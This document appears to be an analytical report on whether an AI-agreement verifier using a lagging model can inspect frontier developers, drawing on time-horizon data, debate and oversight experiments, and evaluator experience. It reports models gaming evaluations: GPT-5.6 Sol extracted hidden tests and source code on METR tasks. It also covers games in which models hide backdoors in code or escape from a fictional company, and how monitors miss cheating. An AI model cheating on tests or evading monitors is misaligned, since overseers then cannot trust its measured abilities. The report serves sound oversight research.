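METR counts a task as long only if people could not easily split it up. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and it treats a search for a few details in ten million words of text the same way. Reading the eight inspectors' 100,000 transcripts is likewise a five-minute task done 100,000 times. A model that can complete tasks of several hours should do well on nearly all of the transcripts, even if it is a year behind the frontier.

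Even a small difference in success rates can mean many more errors. If the frontier model classifies 99.9% of 100,000 transcripts correctly, it makes 100 errors. With odds 14 times worse, the weaker model is right 98.6% of the time and makes about 1,400 errors. The formula may well fail at such high success rates, where many errors come from ambiguous transcripts that every model gets wrong. The verifier can test this by having people check a sample of the transcripts its model discarded.

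Retrying a failed task also works less often than a 50% success rate suggests. METR cites GPT-5, whose time horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated runs of a verifier's model would help only with the mixed third.

Horizons also vary by type of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter ones for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. If the developer's logs can only be read through a graphical program, this weakness could hamper the inspectors more than a year's lag would.

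Models are also weak at judgment. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks resemble two jobs a verifier wants its model to do, designing tests and weighing the argument in a safety report. Lag may matter less here, because a frontier model would often fail too. In those cases, a verifier that updated its model sooner would still need people to do the work.

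An average can also rise smoothly while one skill jumps. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both of AISI's trends for cyber tasks, and AISI could not tell whether a faster trend had begun. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos on trend on the ECI, a general index. Inspectors enforcing a limit on cyber ability in April 2026 would have seen nothing unusual in that index. If their own model dated from just before the jump, it would have been much further behind on cyberattacks than its lag in months implied.

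### The unreleased frontier

The lags measured so far leave out unreleased models. If a developer's in-house models are u months ahead of what the public can use, the total lag is L + u and the ratio of task lengths is 2^((L + u)/d). Nobody publishes u, but several cases from 2026 give rough values.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but limited it to selected organisations. Claude Fable 5 reached the public about two months later. Mythos Preview's lead in hacking was shorter by some measures. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and it beat Mythos Preview on CAISI's hacking puzzles but not at writing exploits.

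The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran mostly on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI (2026) described it as "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's August technical report records an agent running on this model on 26 June, and the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. If Astra was the first public model to match the research model, the lead was at least 69 days. But OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of the two, and another public model may have caught up sooner.

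According to the technical report, the research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Inspectors who looked only at size might therefore have mistaken it for Sol, the weaker model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it by 28 July, so inspectors who arrived in August would have had to ask for stored models as well as running ones to find it. Another unreleased model, from the same family as Astra, was running on 19 July, more than six weeks before Astra's release.

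On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They came from an unreleased model that had also produced OpenAI's claim about the Navier–Stokes equations the month before, so OpenAI had held the model for at least some weeks. Many of the manuscripts include proofs that a computer can check, so outsiders can confirm part of what the model did without access to it. These mathematical results are weak evidence of how good the model would be at hacking or at hiding a training run.

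The longest lead with known dates is Anthropic's. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish confirms in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026. All three were better than any model the public had seen, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. METR published its findings on 5 November, so by then the July model had been ahead of every public model for three to four months. A company has to test a model further after training before it can sell it, but an agreement that forbids building a certain kind of model would apply from the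 day training ended, if not earlier.

Even an evaluator with unusual access can trail the developer by months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November but covers the models Anthropic held on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. By 5 November, Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models.

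The capability gap between released and unreleased models is harder to estimate. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish defends the redactions as protecting commercial secrets and denying other developers a roadmap. The public part includes an estimate that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

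Nobody has shown that task lengths follow that index, but if they did, they would double in just over two months instead of four. A verifier's model six months behind would then handle tasks about a seventh as long as the frontier model's, instead of a third. The acceleration is also less clear without the internal models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace. A verifier that watches only public releases could therefore notice an acceleration late.

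These cases are a poor sample because they cover only two companies and came to light through a break-in, a voluntary review and the companies' own announcements. No comparable dates exist for Google, Meta or the Chinese developers. The lead presumably also varies through the year, peaking just before each release. A developer can widen it at any time by giving its own model far more computing power than customers can afford.

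### A worked estimate for July 2026

Suppose inspectors used GLM-5.2 on 15 July 2026, about a month after its release and the day before Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Suppose also that they installed it at once and did not train it further. Their total lag is the model's lag behind public models at release, plus the month since release, plus the developer's internal lead.

The low estimate uses the four-month lag that AISI found on short cyber tasks and assumes a one-month internal lead, about what a developer would have if a competitor released something similar within weeks. The middle estimate uses CAISI's overall lag of six months and a two-month lead, as with Mythos Preview. The high estimate uses a ten-month lag, the upper end of the range for open-weight models on held-out benchmarks, and a four-month lead, the most that the July model at Anthropic supports. All three estimates treat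 the lead as constant and assume that task lengths grow at the same rate on inspection work as on METR's tasks.

| Estimate | Lag at release | Since release | Internal lead | Total lag | Tasks shorter by (doubling every 4 months) | Tasks shorter by (doubling every 7 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 months | 1 month | 1 month | 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| Middle | 6 months | 1 month | 2 months | 9 months | 4.8 times | 2.4 times |
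| High | 10 months | 1 month | 4 months | 15 months | 13 times | 4.4 times |

These ratios are converted from the lag in months, not measured, because METR's chart had no time horizon for GLM-5.2 in early September. The ECI allows a rough check. GLM-5.2 scored 10.5 points below Claude Fable 5, the best public model in mid-July, and a two-month lead for unreleased models adds 2.3 points at the usual rate of progress. At 5 points per doubling of time horizon, the total gap of about 13 points means GLM-5.2 can handle tasks about a sixth as long as the best unreleased model can, which is somewhat worse than the middle estimate.

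Suppose a developer's best in-house model completes 16-hour tasks half the time, the longest horizon METR considered reliable. If horizons double every four months, GLM-5.2 would have the same success rate on tasks of 5.7 hours on the low estimate of the lag, 3.4 hours on the middle one and 1.2 hours on the high one. Tracing a suspicious allocation of computing time through a developer's records might take a skilled person a full working day. On all three estimates, GLM-5.2 would fail at such a task more often than not, while the developer's model would usually succeed.

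The doubling time affects the result more than the internal lead does. If the developer had no unreleased models, the high estimate would fall from 13 to about 7. If task lengths doubled every seven months instead of every four, the high estimate would fall to 4.4. A verifier could measure the doubling time for its own work, without any developer's permission, by giving each new public model the same set of old case files.

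## Theory and experiments on weaker models judging stronger ones

A model that can't complete a task may still be able to check someone else's attempt at it. If checking were always easier than doing, a lag of nine months would matter much less than the difference in task lengths suggests. In theory, a very weak checker can detect a far stronger system's false claim if the claim has the right form, or if an opponent as strong as that system attacks it. In experiments, an opponent's criticism helps weaker judges in some settings but not others. Neither the theory nor the experiments help much when a verifier has to search a developer's files for a violation nobody has pointed out.

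The results also depend on whether the stronger side tries to help the judge, mislead it or neither. A developer that has kept the agreement will usually cooperate and make its evidence easy to check, while one that has cheated will try to mislead. A model answering ordinary test questions does neither, because its answers don't depend on who judges them. Inspectors may encounter all three cases without knowing which is which.

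### Checking and doing

A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. A small program can check every line even if it can't find the proof itself. Many of OpenAI's October manuscripts come with such proofs.

A proof checker rejects an invalid proof whether or not its author was honest. But the statement proved may not cover everything the verifier needs to know. If a developer proves that the training runs in a log used fewer than 10^25 operations in total, the checker can confirm the total but not that the log lists every run.

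Some checks of AI training work this way. Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Multiplying two tables with 10,000 rows and columns normally takes 10^12 multiplications. A checker who has the claimed answer can multiply all three tables by one random column of zeros and ones and see whether the results agree, which takes about 3 × 10^8. If the answer is wrong, each test has at least a 50% chance of catching it. Twenty tests would miss a wrong answer less than once in a million times, using less than a hundredth of the multiplications in the original calculation. The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published this method in the 1970s. Real chips round their results, so inspectors would have to allow for small differences.

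### Interactive proofs

Freivalds' test works because the developer commits to an answer before it learns the random column. An interactive proof extends this idea to repeated exchanges between a strong prover and a weak verifier. In each round, the prover makes a claim and the verifier asks a random question whose answer it can check. An honest prover with a true claim passes every round, while any prover with a false claim fails with high probability.

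For example, a colour-blind inspector holds two balls that a prover says have different colours. The inspector puts them behind his back, swaps them or not at random, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. The prover always knows if the colours differ, but can only guess if the balls are identical, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the inspector can be almost certain that the colours differ, even though he can't see the difference himself.

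*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies this to a person reviewing one model's answer. However persuasive the model's argument is, the person accepts the answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a bounded chance of passing a false claim.

The guarantee holds only if the bound is correct. The bound can be proved for matrix multiplication, but it would have to be estimated for a question such as whether a log entry looks like a routine test. Inspectors would have to measure how often their model wrongly labels an entry as routine, using old cases with known answers. A cheating developer's entries may be harder to judge than those cases, which would make the measured rate too low.

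### Debate

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate for claims that a judge could never check in full. Two AI models argue before a weaker judge, and each tries to point out the other's errors.

Suppose a developer's model gives a figure for the total computing used by 1,024 training runs, and the judge has time to examine only one run. The model divides the runs into two halves and gives a subtotal for each. An opponent disputes one of the subtotals, and the first model divides that half again. After ten rounds, one run is left, and the judge reads its log. If the total is false, at least one subtotal must be false at every stage, so an opponent that has the real figures can always lead the judge to a false figure. The opponent has no false figure to find if the total and all the subtotals are true.

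This kind of debate works only if the claim splits into parts, at least one of which is false whenever the whole is false. The judge must also judge the last small step correctly. The opponent must be able to recognise the false part, which is why the theory assumes two equally capable debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, add that the guarantees hold only once the debaters have finished training on the judge's verdicts. Almost all the experiments below skip that training and instead instruct existing models to argue.

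Many real arguments don't split into parts as neatly as a sum does. A safety report may rest on a hundred loosely connected judgments, and a dishonest debater could make an argument too tangled for the judge to evaluate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises two attempts to strengthen the theory. Doubly-efficient debate (2023) lets an honest debater win with a feasible amount of computing even if the dishonest one has vastly more. Prover-estimator debate (2025) aims to reduce the risk from tangled arguments.

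A verifier's own model could serve as the judge, but it is usually too weak to be the opponent. A second copy of the developer's model could fill that role, though the developer might have trained it to protect the company's interests. A rival company's model could also do it, but it would have to read confidential files, so both companies would need to trust some arrangement like the sealed hardware that *Auditor in a box* describes.

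### Searching without a pointer

An inspector's search differs from a debate because nobody tells the model where to look. Suppose a model judges any single code change correctly 99% of the time. If a debate opponent points to one change, the model has to judge only that change. If the model has to search 100,000 changes that include one violation, it will probably flag the violation, but it will also flag about 1,000 compliant changes.

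An opponent's explanation could also help when the model has a blind spot and would miss the violation on every reading, because understanding an explained flaw is easier than noticing it.

Usually no short piece of evidence can show that a file contains no violation, but a cooperative developer can supply some of the missing evidence by registering every run in advance and reconciling the list with its chips' records. This replaces part of the search with arithmetic. A cheating developer will do no more to ease the search than the rules require.

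### Success rates as the gap grows

Scalable oversight is the supervision of stronger AI systems by weaker ones. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how its success depends on the difference in ability between the two. They set up games between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat the Guard. In all four main games, they instructed the stronger side to mislead or argue for an assigned answer.

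Each model gets separate ratings for playing Guard and playing Houdini. As on CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten.

Engels and colleagues then relate skill in a game to general ability g. Below some level g₁, a model can't play the game at all, and its rating stays flat at a minimum E₁. Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, its rating is

E₁ + α(g − g₁),

where α is the number of points of skill that each point of general ability adds. Above g₂ the rating is flat again, because the model already plays as well as anyone can.

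The full pattern appeared in a toy game where players take turns counting towards 21. Weak models wrote programs that played badly, somewhat stronger models wrote better programs, and the strongest found the perfect strategy and so could not improve further.

The effect of a lag on inspection may depend on which plateau the verifier's model is on for a given task. If sorting transcripts is so easy that an old model is already on the upper plateau, a longer lag does no harm. If the verifier's model is still on the lower plateau for tracing hidden computing, the verifier may find nothing, even if its model is only slightly behind one that can do the job. Nobody has fitted these curves to inspection work, so testing is needed to find which plateau applies to each task.

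Engels and colleagues used 14 models in their main experiments, from Llama 3.2 3B to a version of GPT-4o. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers.

| Game | The stronger side's task | Whose skill rises with general ability | Overseer's success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hide its role from a group of villagers | Both sides', the overseer's faster | 13.5% |
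| Debate | Persuade a judge of an assigned answer | The judge's only | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a harmful change in working code | Both sides', the attacker's faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | The overseer's only | 9.4% |

Although the debate figure is the highest of the four, it is close to the 50% a judge would score by guessing at random. At a gap of 400 points, the judge therefore gains almost nothing from the debate. In the other three games, an overseer that played at random would almost never win.

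Backdoor Code is the closest of the four to an inspector's work. The attacker altered a short competition program so that it still passed its ordinary tests but gave a wrong answer for one chosen input. The overseer read the program five times and took the majority verdict. A verifier would read far larger programs, where a change could span many files.

The 10.0% for this game is an extrapolation to a gap of 400 points. The strongest and weakest of the 14 models are only 274 points apart, and even the strongest attackers did not significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers. The forecast is therefore far worse for the overseer than the test results. It also assumes that both skills continue along straight lines, although the forecasting model allows for plateaus. Working backdoors from stronger attackers were no harder to detect than those from weaker ones, which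 is another reason to doubt that oversight success would fall so quickly.

In another respect the four success rates may be too high. They assume that the overseer doesn't have to judge the strongest model directly. It can first vet a slightly stronger model, which then vets a stronger one still, and so on, with the number of steps that gives the best result. If each side gains one point of skill per point of general ability, the chance that all n steps succeed is

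(1 + 10^((D − A + A/n)/400))^(−n),

where A is the gap in general ability and D is the stronger side's lead in the game. With A = 500 and D = 300, a single step succeeds 15% of the time and two steps 18%. A third step lowers the chance to 16%, because every additional step is another chance to fail. A verifier could use such a chain to vet a new open-weight model before relying on it, but when it judges a developer's model directly it has only one step.

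### What 400 points means in months

Based on the ratings that Engels and colleagues list, a gain of 400 points would take roughly 25 months. Gemini Pro, which Google released in December 2023, has 1131 points, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, from February 2025, has 1356. That is a gain of 225 points in 14 months, or about 16 a month.

Google started well behind OpenAI and was catching up, so the frontier probably rose more slowly than that. Meta's 70-billion-parameter models gained only 48 points between April and December 2024, though keeping models the same size gives up one source of improvement. These ratings stop in early 2025. If they have since risen twice as fast, a gain of 400 points would take about a year. Two years seems a reasonable central estimate, with a lot of uncertainty on both sides.

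On that estimate, a gap of 400 points is much wider than most verifiers should expect. The middle estimate for July 2026 is a total lag of nine months, which would be about 145 points. In a game where equally able players have even odds and each point of general ability adds a point of skill, the overseer would win about 30% of the time at a gap of 145 points and 9% at 400.

CAISI rates models on their success at technical tasks, whereas Chatbot Arena rates them on which answers people prefer, so points on the two scales are not interchangeable. The frontier recently gained about 54 points a month on CAISI's scale, and at that rate it gains 400 points in about seven months. Someone who confused the two scales would conclude that a verifier seven months behind had only a 10% chance of detecting a backdoor.

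### When debate helps a weaker judge

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues ran the first broad test of weak AI judges. They took 128 questions from each of nine collections, covering reading comprehension, mathematics, logic, science and images, and gave the judge two possible answers to each. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued about the answers, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. These models are all obsolete, so the pattern of results is more informative than the scores.

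Kenton and colleagues mainly compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were more accurate with debate on every type of task, but consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant is wrong half the time. A more demanding test is whether judges are more accurate with debate than when they answer alone.

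Debate passed that test mainly where the debaters had information the judge lacked. In the reading tasks, only the debaters had the article, and all the judges except Gemma 7B, the weakest, did better with a debate than without one. They did better still when they could read the article themselves. This applies quite directly to inspections. If a developer offers to have its own model summarise the training logs, inspectors should ask for the logs themselves, even if their own model is worse at reading them.

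When the judge and debaters had the same text, the results were mixed. Debate slightly helped GPT-3.5 as a judge and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemma 7B did better without debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was no weaker than the debaters. More rounds of argument had no significant effect.

Kenton and colleagues also looked separately at cases where the stronger model defended the answer it would have chosen anyway. The model had no instruction to deceive, and it was right in 71% to 88% of these cases, depending on the type of task. When it acted as a single consultant, judges mostly agreed with it, whether it was right or wrong. Debate made judges noticeably better at rejecting wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting right ones, which should suit a verifier worried about missed violations.

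Two studies from 2026 repeat the test with much stronger models. Elasky and colleagues had one model solve a programming problem or an abstract puzzle, and a second copy of it agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Neither copy had instructions to mislead the judge, so both were indifferent. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well it identifies correct and incorrect solutions.

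| Stronger model | Judge | Tasks | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | none measurable |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | none measurable |

Claude Opus 4.5 is less than three months older than Opus 4.6, yet it solved 29% of the puzzles alone and Opus 4.6 solved 61%. With Opus 4.6 as critic, Opus 4.5 became much better at judging solutions, even though it couldn't solve most of the puzzles itself.

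In the pairs where debate helped, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections, for example by working through an input that the critic said would break the program. In the pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge. After hearing from a critic, those judges checked solutions far less often and treated the critic's opinion as evidence in itself. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the critic's advantage from general ability.

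Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals added no measurable benefit, so the method takes little compute. Before relying on a critic, a verifier could test both models on old cases with known answers to see whether the critic does better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. But the method again requires a critic better than the verifier's own model, so it doesn't help inspectors who have no access to one.

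The second study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate 100 pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technical developments. In each debate, one copy had to defend the false statement. The effect on AI judges' accuracy ranged from significant gains to losses. GPT-5.2, released within weeks of the debaters, improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4, about six months older than the debaters, fell from 85% to 79%, although the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

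The difference between the two studies may come from whether the critic could choose its side. If the critic is free to agree, the judge can learn from its decision to object as well as from its arguments. The judge has only the arguments to go on when one copy always has to object. Inspectors should therefore leave their critic free to say that a developer's claim is sound.

A longer-term risk is that models trained against a weak judge can learn to exploit its mistakes, as Carro and colleagues report from earlier work. This gives a verifier a reason to keep its final judge secret.

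### People as the weaker judge

People will make the final decisions in most inspections, and debate helped them more than it helped most AI judges in experiments by Carro and colleagues. The experiments collected 507 judgments from people, whose accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but did not change significantly with a single consultant. Accuracy started low partly because the experiment was balanced so that about half the judges began with a false general belief about the topic. Even so, 57.6% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. When several people judged the same debate and their votes were weighted by confidence, the group reached 65.3%. None of the voting methods significantly improved the accuracy of panels of AI judges.

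Inspectors will often know what a developer claims before they examine its evidence. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether knowing a claim in advance leads people to accept wrong answers. In their first study, 192 people without specialist knowledge talked with GPT-4 about hard questions with two possible answers. GPT-4 answered normally and was right 75% of the time. The participants knew that it was usually but not always right. Before talking with it, half of them read its arguments for both answers.

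Reading both arguments gave no overall advantage, but it did improve accuracy in the cases where GPT-4 was wrong. This is encouraging for a verifier, whose inspectors need to catch false claims. If 99 of a developer's 100 claims are true, inspectors who believe all of them will be right 99% of the time but miss the only false one.

In a second study, participants read long answers from GPT-4 and then researched them online. One group also had GPT-4's advice on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. An inspector who spends a day confirming a safety report may likewise become more confident in it, whether or not it is true.

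Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had done better than either the model or people alone. On factual questions, participants who talked with the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. The original success may have come partly from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers on the rest. That approach works less well as models improve, because people know fewer things that the model doesn't.

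### Models that make the same mistakes

A verifier without a strong critic could try to make up for a weak judge by using several. How much this helps depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes. In all the studies that follow, the judged models answered ordinary questions or the test used existing answers, so the answers were not designed to fool the judges.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. If k judges have an average correlation of φ between their errors, together they carry as much information as

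k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. The nine models' correlation was 0.39, so they were worth 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 2.6. On 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, all nine were wrong. If the errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would be likely. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, and on two other sets of questions the best member did better than the panel.

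These figures may overstate the problem. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and a third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people rejected. There is less room for such disagreement about whether a training run appears in a log.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Part of that correlation comes from the events rather than the models, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

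For a verifier, the comparison between an older model and a frontier one matters more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, even though the models come from three different companies. Between frontier models and small open-weight ones, the correlation was only 0.07.

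To see what this could mean for an inspection, suppose that two judges each miss a fifth of violations and that a person examines anything either of them flags. With a correlation of ρ between their misses, both miss a violation with probability

0.2² + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8.

If two judges' errors were independent, 4% of violations would get past both. That share would rise to about 5% if their errors had a correlation of 0.07, and to 13% at 0.56. A second model that makes different mistakes could therefore help more than a higher-quality one.

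However, the open-weight models in that study were small, such as Llama 3.1 8B, and right only about two-thirds of the time. They would miss far more than a fifth of violations, and their errors may look independent partly because they get so many easy items wrong. Adding five of them to six frontier models raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three best frontier models scored 93.3% without them. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3%.

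A verifier would choose a much stronger open-weight model, and stronger models share more of their mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this for 130 models, with an index that removes the agreement one would expect by chance. In its simplest form, the index is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

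Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. The index measures agreement beyond that level, so it is 0.5 if they match on 91% of questions, halfway between 82% and 100%. It was higher among more capable models, even when they came from different developers. A verifier that shortens its lag may therefore get a better judge, but one whose errors are less independent of the frontier model's.

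Goel and colleagues also found that judges give higher marks to models that make mistakes like their own. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models rated a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, even though the Llama model was more accurate. The effect remained after they controlled for the judged models' accuracy.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) shows how shared errors distort a weaker judge's grading of a stronger model. On one collection of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. The researchers then graded other models using each judge's own answers as the key, which overrated models less accurate than the judge and underrated more accurate ones.

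For example, suppose a judge answers 70% of the questions correctly, and a developer's model answers those and another 20% correctly. The judge marks an answer correct only if it matches the judge's own. It will accept the 70% that both get right and reject the 20% that only the developer's model gets right. Both are wrong on the remaining 10%, and if they give the same wrong answer to 60% of those questions, the judge accepts another 6% of the total. The developer's model scores 76%, although it answered 90% correctly.

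This error is dangerous for inspectors enforcing a limit on ability, because a model above the limit could appear to be below it. Inspectors can avoid the error by grading against a correct, independent answer key or by running the answer to see whether it works. Where neither is possible, people have to grade at least some of the answers. Kohli cites a 2025 proof by Dorner and colleagues that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting its bias can reduce the number of reliably graded answers needed by more than half. Inspectors who would need experts to grade 1,000 answers without the judge would still need at least 500 with it.

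## What evaluators meet when they test models stronger than their tools

Organisations that test frontier models already do part of a verifier's job, and since 2025 they have described in some detail what went wrong. Having a newer model to test with would have prevented only some of these failures. Such a model helps people find mistakes in a test's answer key and would probably catch more cheating by the model under test, but it would have done little about tests that were too easy or settings that limited the tested model's performance. Evaluators could reliably overcome deliberate underperformance only when they could train the model themselves.

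### Tests that run out

METR can estimate a model's time horizon only if the test suite contains tasks that the model often fails. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, the fitted curve of success rate against task length falls to 50% beyond the longest tasks. This happened with Claude Mythos Preview. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a skilled person 16 hours or longer, so METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours.

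Five tasks are too few to measure a model's success rate precisely. If a model solves three of them, its true success rate on tasks of that length could be anything from about 15% to 95%. But a lower bound is sometimes enough. Inspectors could have declared a violation of a 12-hour limit, but they couldn't have told whether a 30-hour limit had been broken.

A newer model would not have supplied the missing tasks. METR needs tasks whose success software can check, and professionals have to complete most of them first. Twenty new tasks of 40 hours each, with three professionals on every task, would take 2,400 hours of skilled work. METR's November tests showed that models can't yet take over designing the tasks.

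Tests also go out of date quickly. SWE-Bench Pro is a set of programming tasks from real software projects. The best pass rate on its public part rose from 23% to 80% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A verifier therefore has to commission tests for models that don't exist yet.

Evaluators also need time to run the tasks. One of METR's evaluations takes at least one to two weeks, although its thousand or so runs could in theory finish in a day. The delay arises because software breaks, tasks need repairs and people have to review suspicious runs. A stronger model might well shorten the process, since much of the work is ordinary programming.

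### When the model cheats

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and could not settle on a time horizon because the model cheated so often. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's interim submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

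METR normally counts a cheating run as a failure, which gives Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). If cheating runs count as successes, the horizon exceeds 270 hours. If METR excludes them, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). The interval is wide because Sol cheated on several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model, and excluding those runs left no data for those tasks.

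A model's measured success rate can depend on how the evaluator scores cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the evaluator excludes the four cheating runs.

The choice of rule also changes how Sol compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. An agreement with a 24-hour limit would have allowed Sol under METR's usual rule and forbidden it under the other two. The parties would have to agree on the scoring rule before testing.

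METR considers none of the three figures robust. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far beyond other leading models partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI. Inspectors could hardly rely on scores from the company they were inspecting. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says that OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on confidential information.

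METR uses language models and keyword searches to find cheating in its runs, and its staff also flag runs by hand. Several people then check every flagged run. METR does not name the language models in its description of this process, so outsiders can't tell how far those models lag behind the ones they check.

According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a reviewer can easily recognise some cheating when the model describes its strategy, but in other cases has to know the task and read the code carefully. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, which should have made more of the cheating easy to recognise.

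In 2025, automatic methods for detecting cheating raised so many false alarms that METR used them only to choose which runs people should read. One method flagged suspiciously high scores. When METR's staff read every run in three groups of tasks where this method had found cheating, they found far more, because many attempts to cheat had failed and so had not produced high scores. METR also had no labelled examples for checking its monitors, so it built a collection that includes 103 cases of unprompted cheating, along with confirmed honest runs (METR, 2025).

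A newer monitoring model would probably recognise more of the cheating that requires careful code reading. But when the rule being verified limits a model's ability, a missed cheat makes the tested model look stronger than it is, so a verifier with a weak monitor would be more likely to accuse a compliant developer than to overlook a violation. Scoring can cause the opposite error if every detected cheat counts as a failure, because a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly then scores below its real ability.

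A better monitor would not have resolved the dispute over Sol's score, because METR calculated all three figures after it found the cheating. To resolve it, the evaluator has to close the loophole and rerun the task. This takes time and a programmer, and the model may find another loophole.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, yet a large share of them contained errors. A May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were right and had people check them. It released a new version in June, and its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350.

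Epoch AI does not name a model in these notices or say how many of the errors people found without AI. The review evidently caught many mistakes that mathematicians had missed, but this case does not show whether a model a year older would have caught them too.

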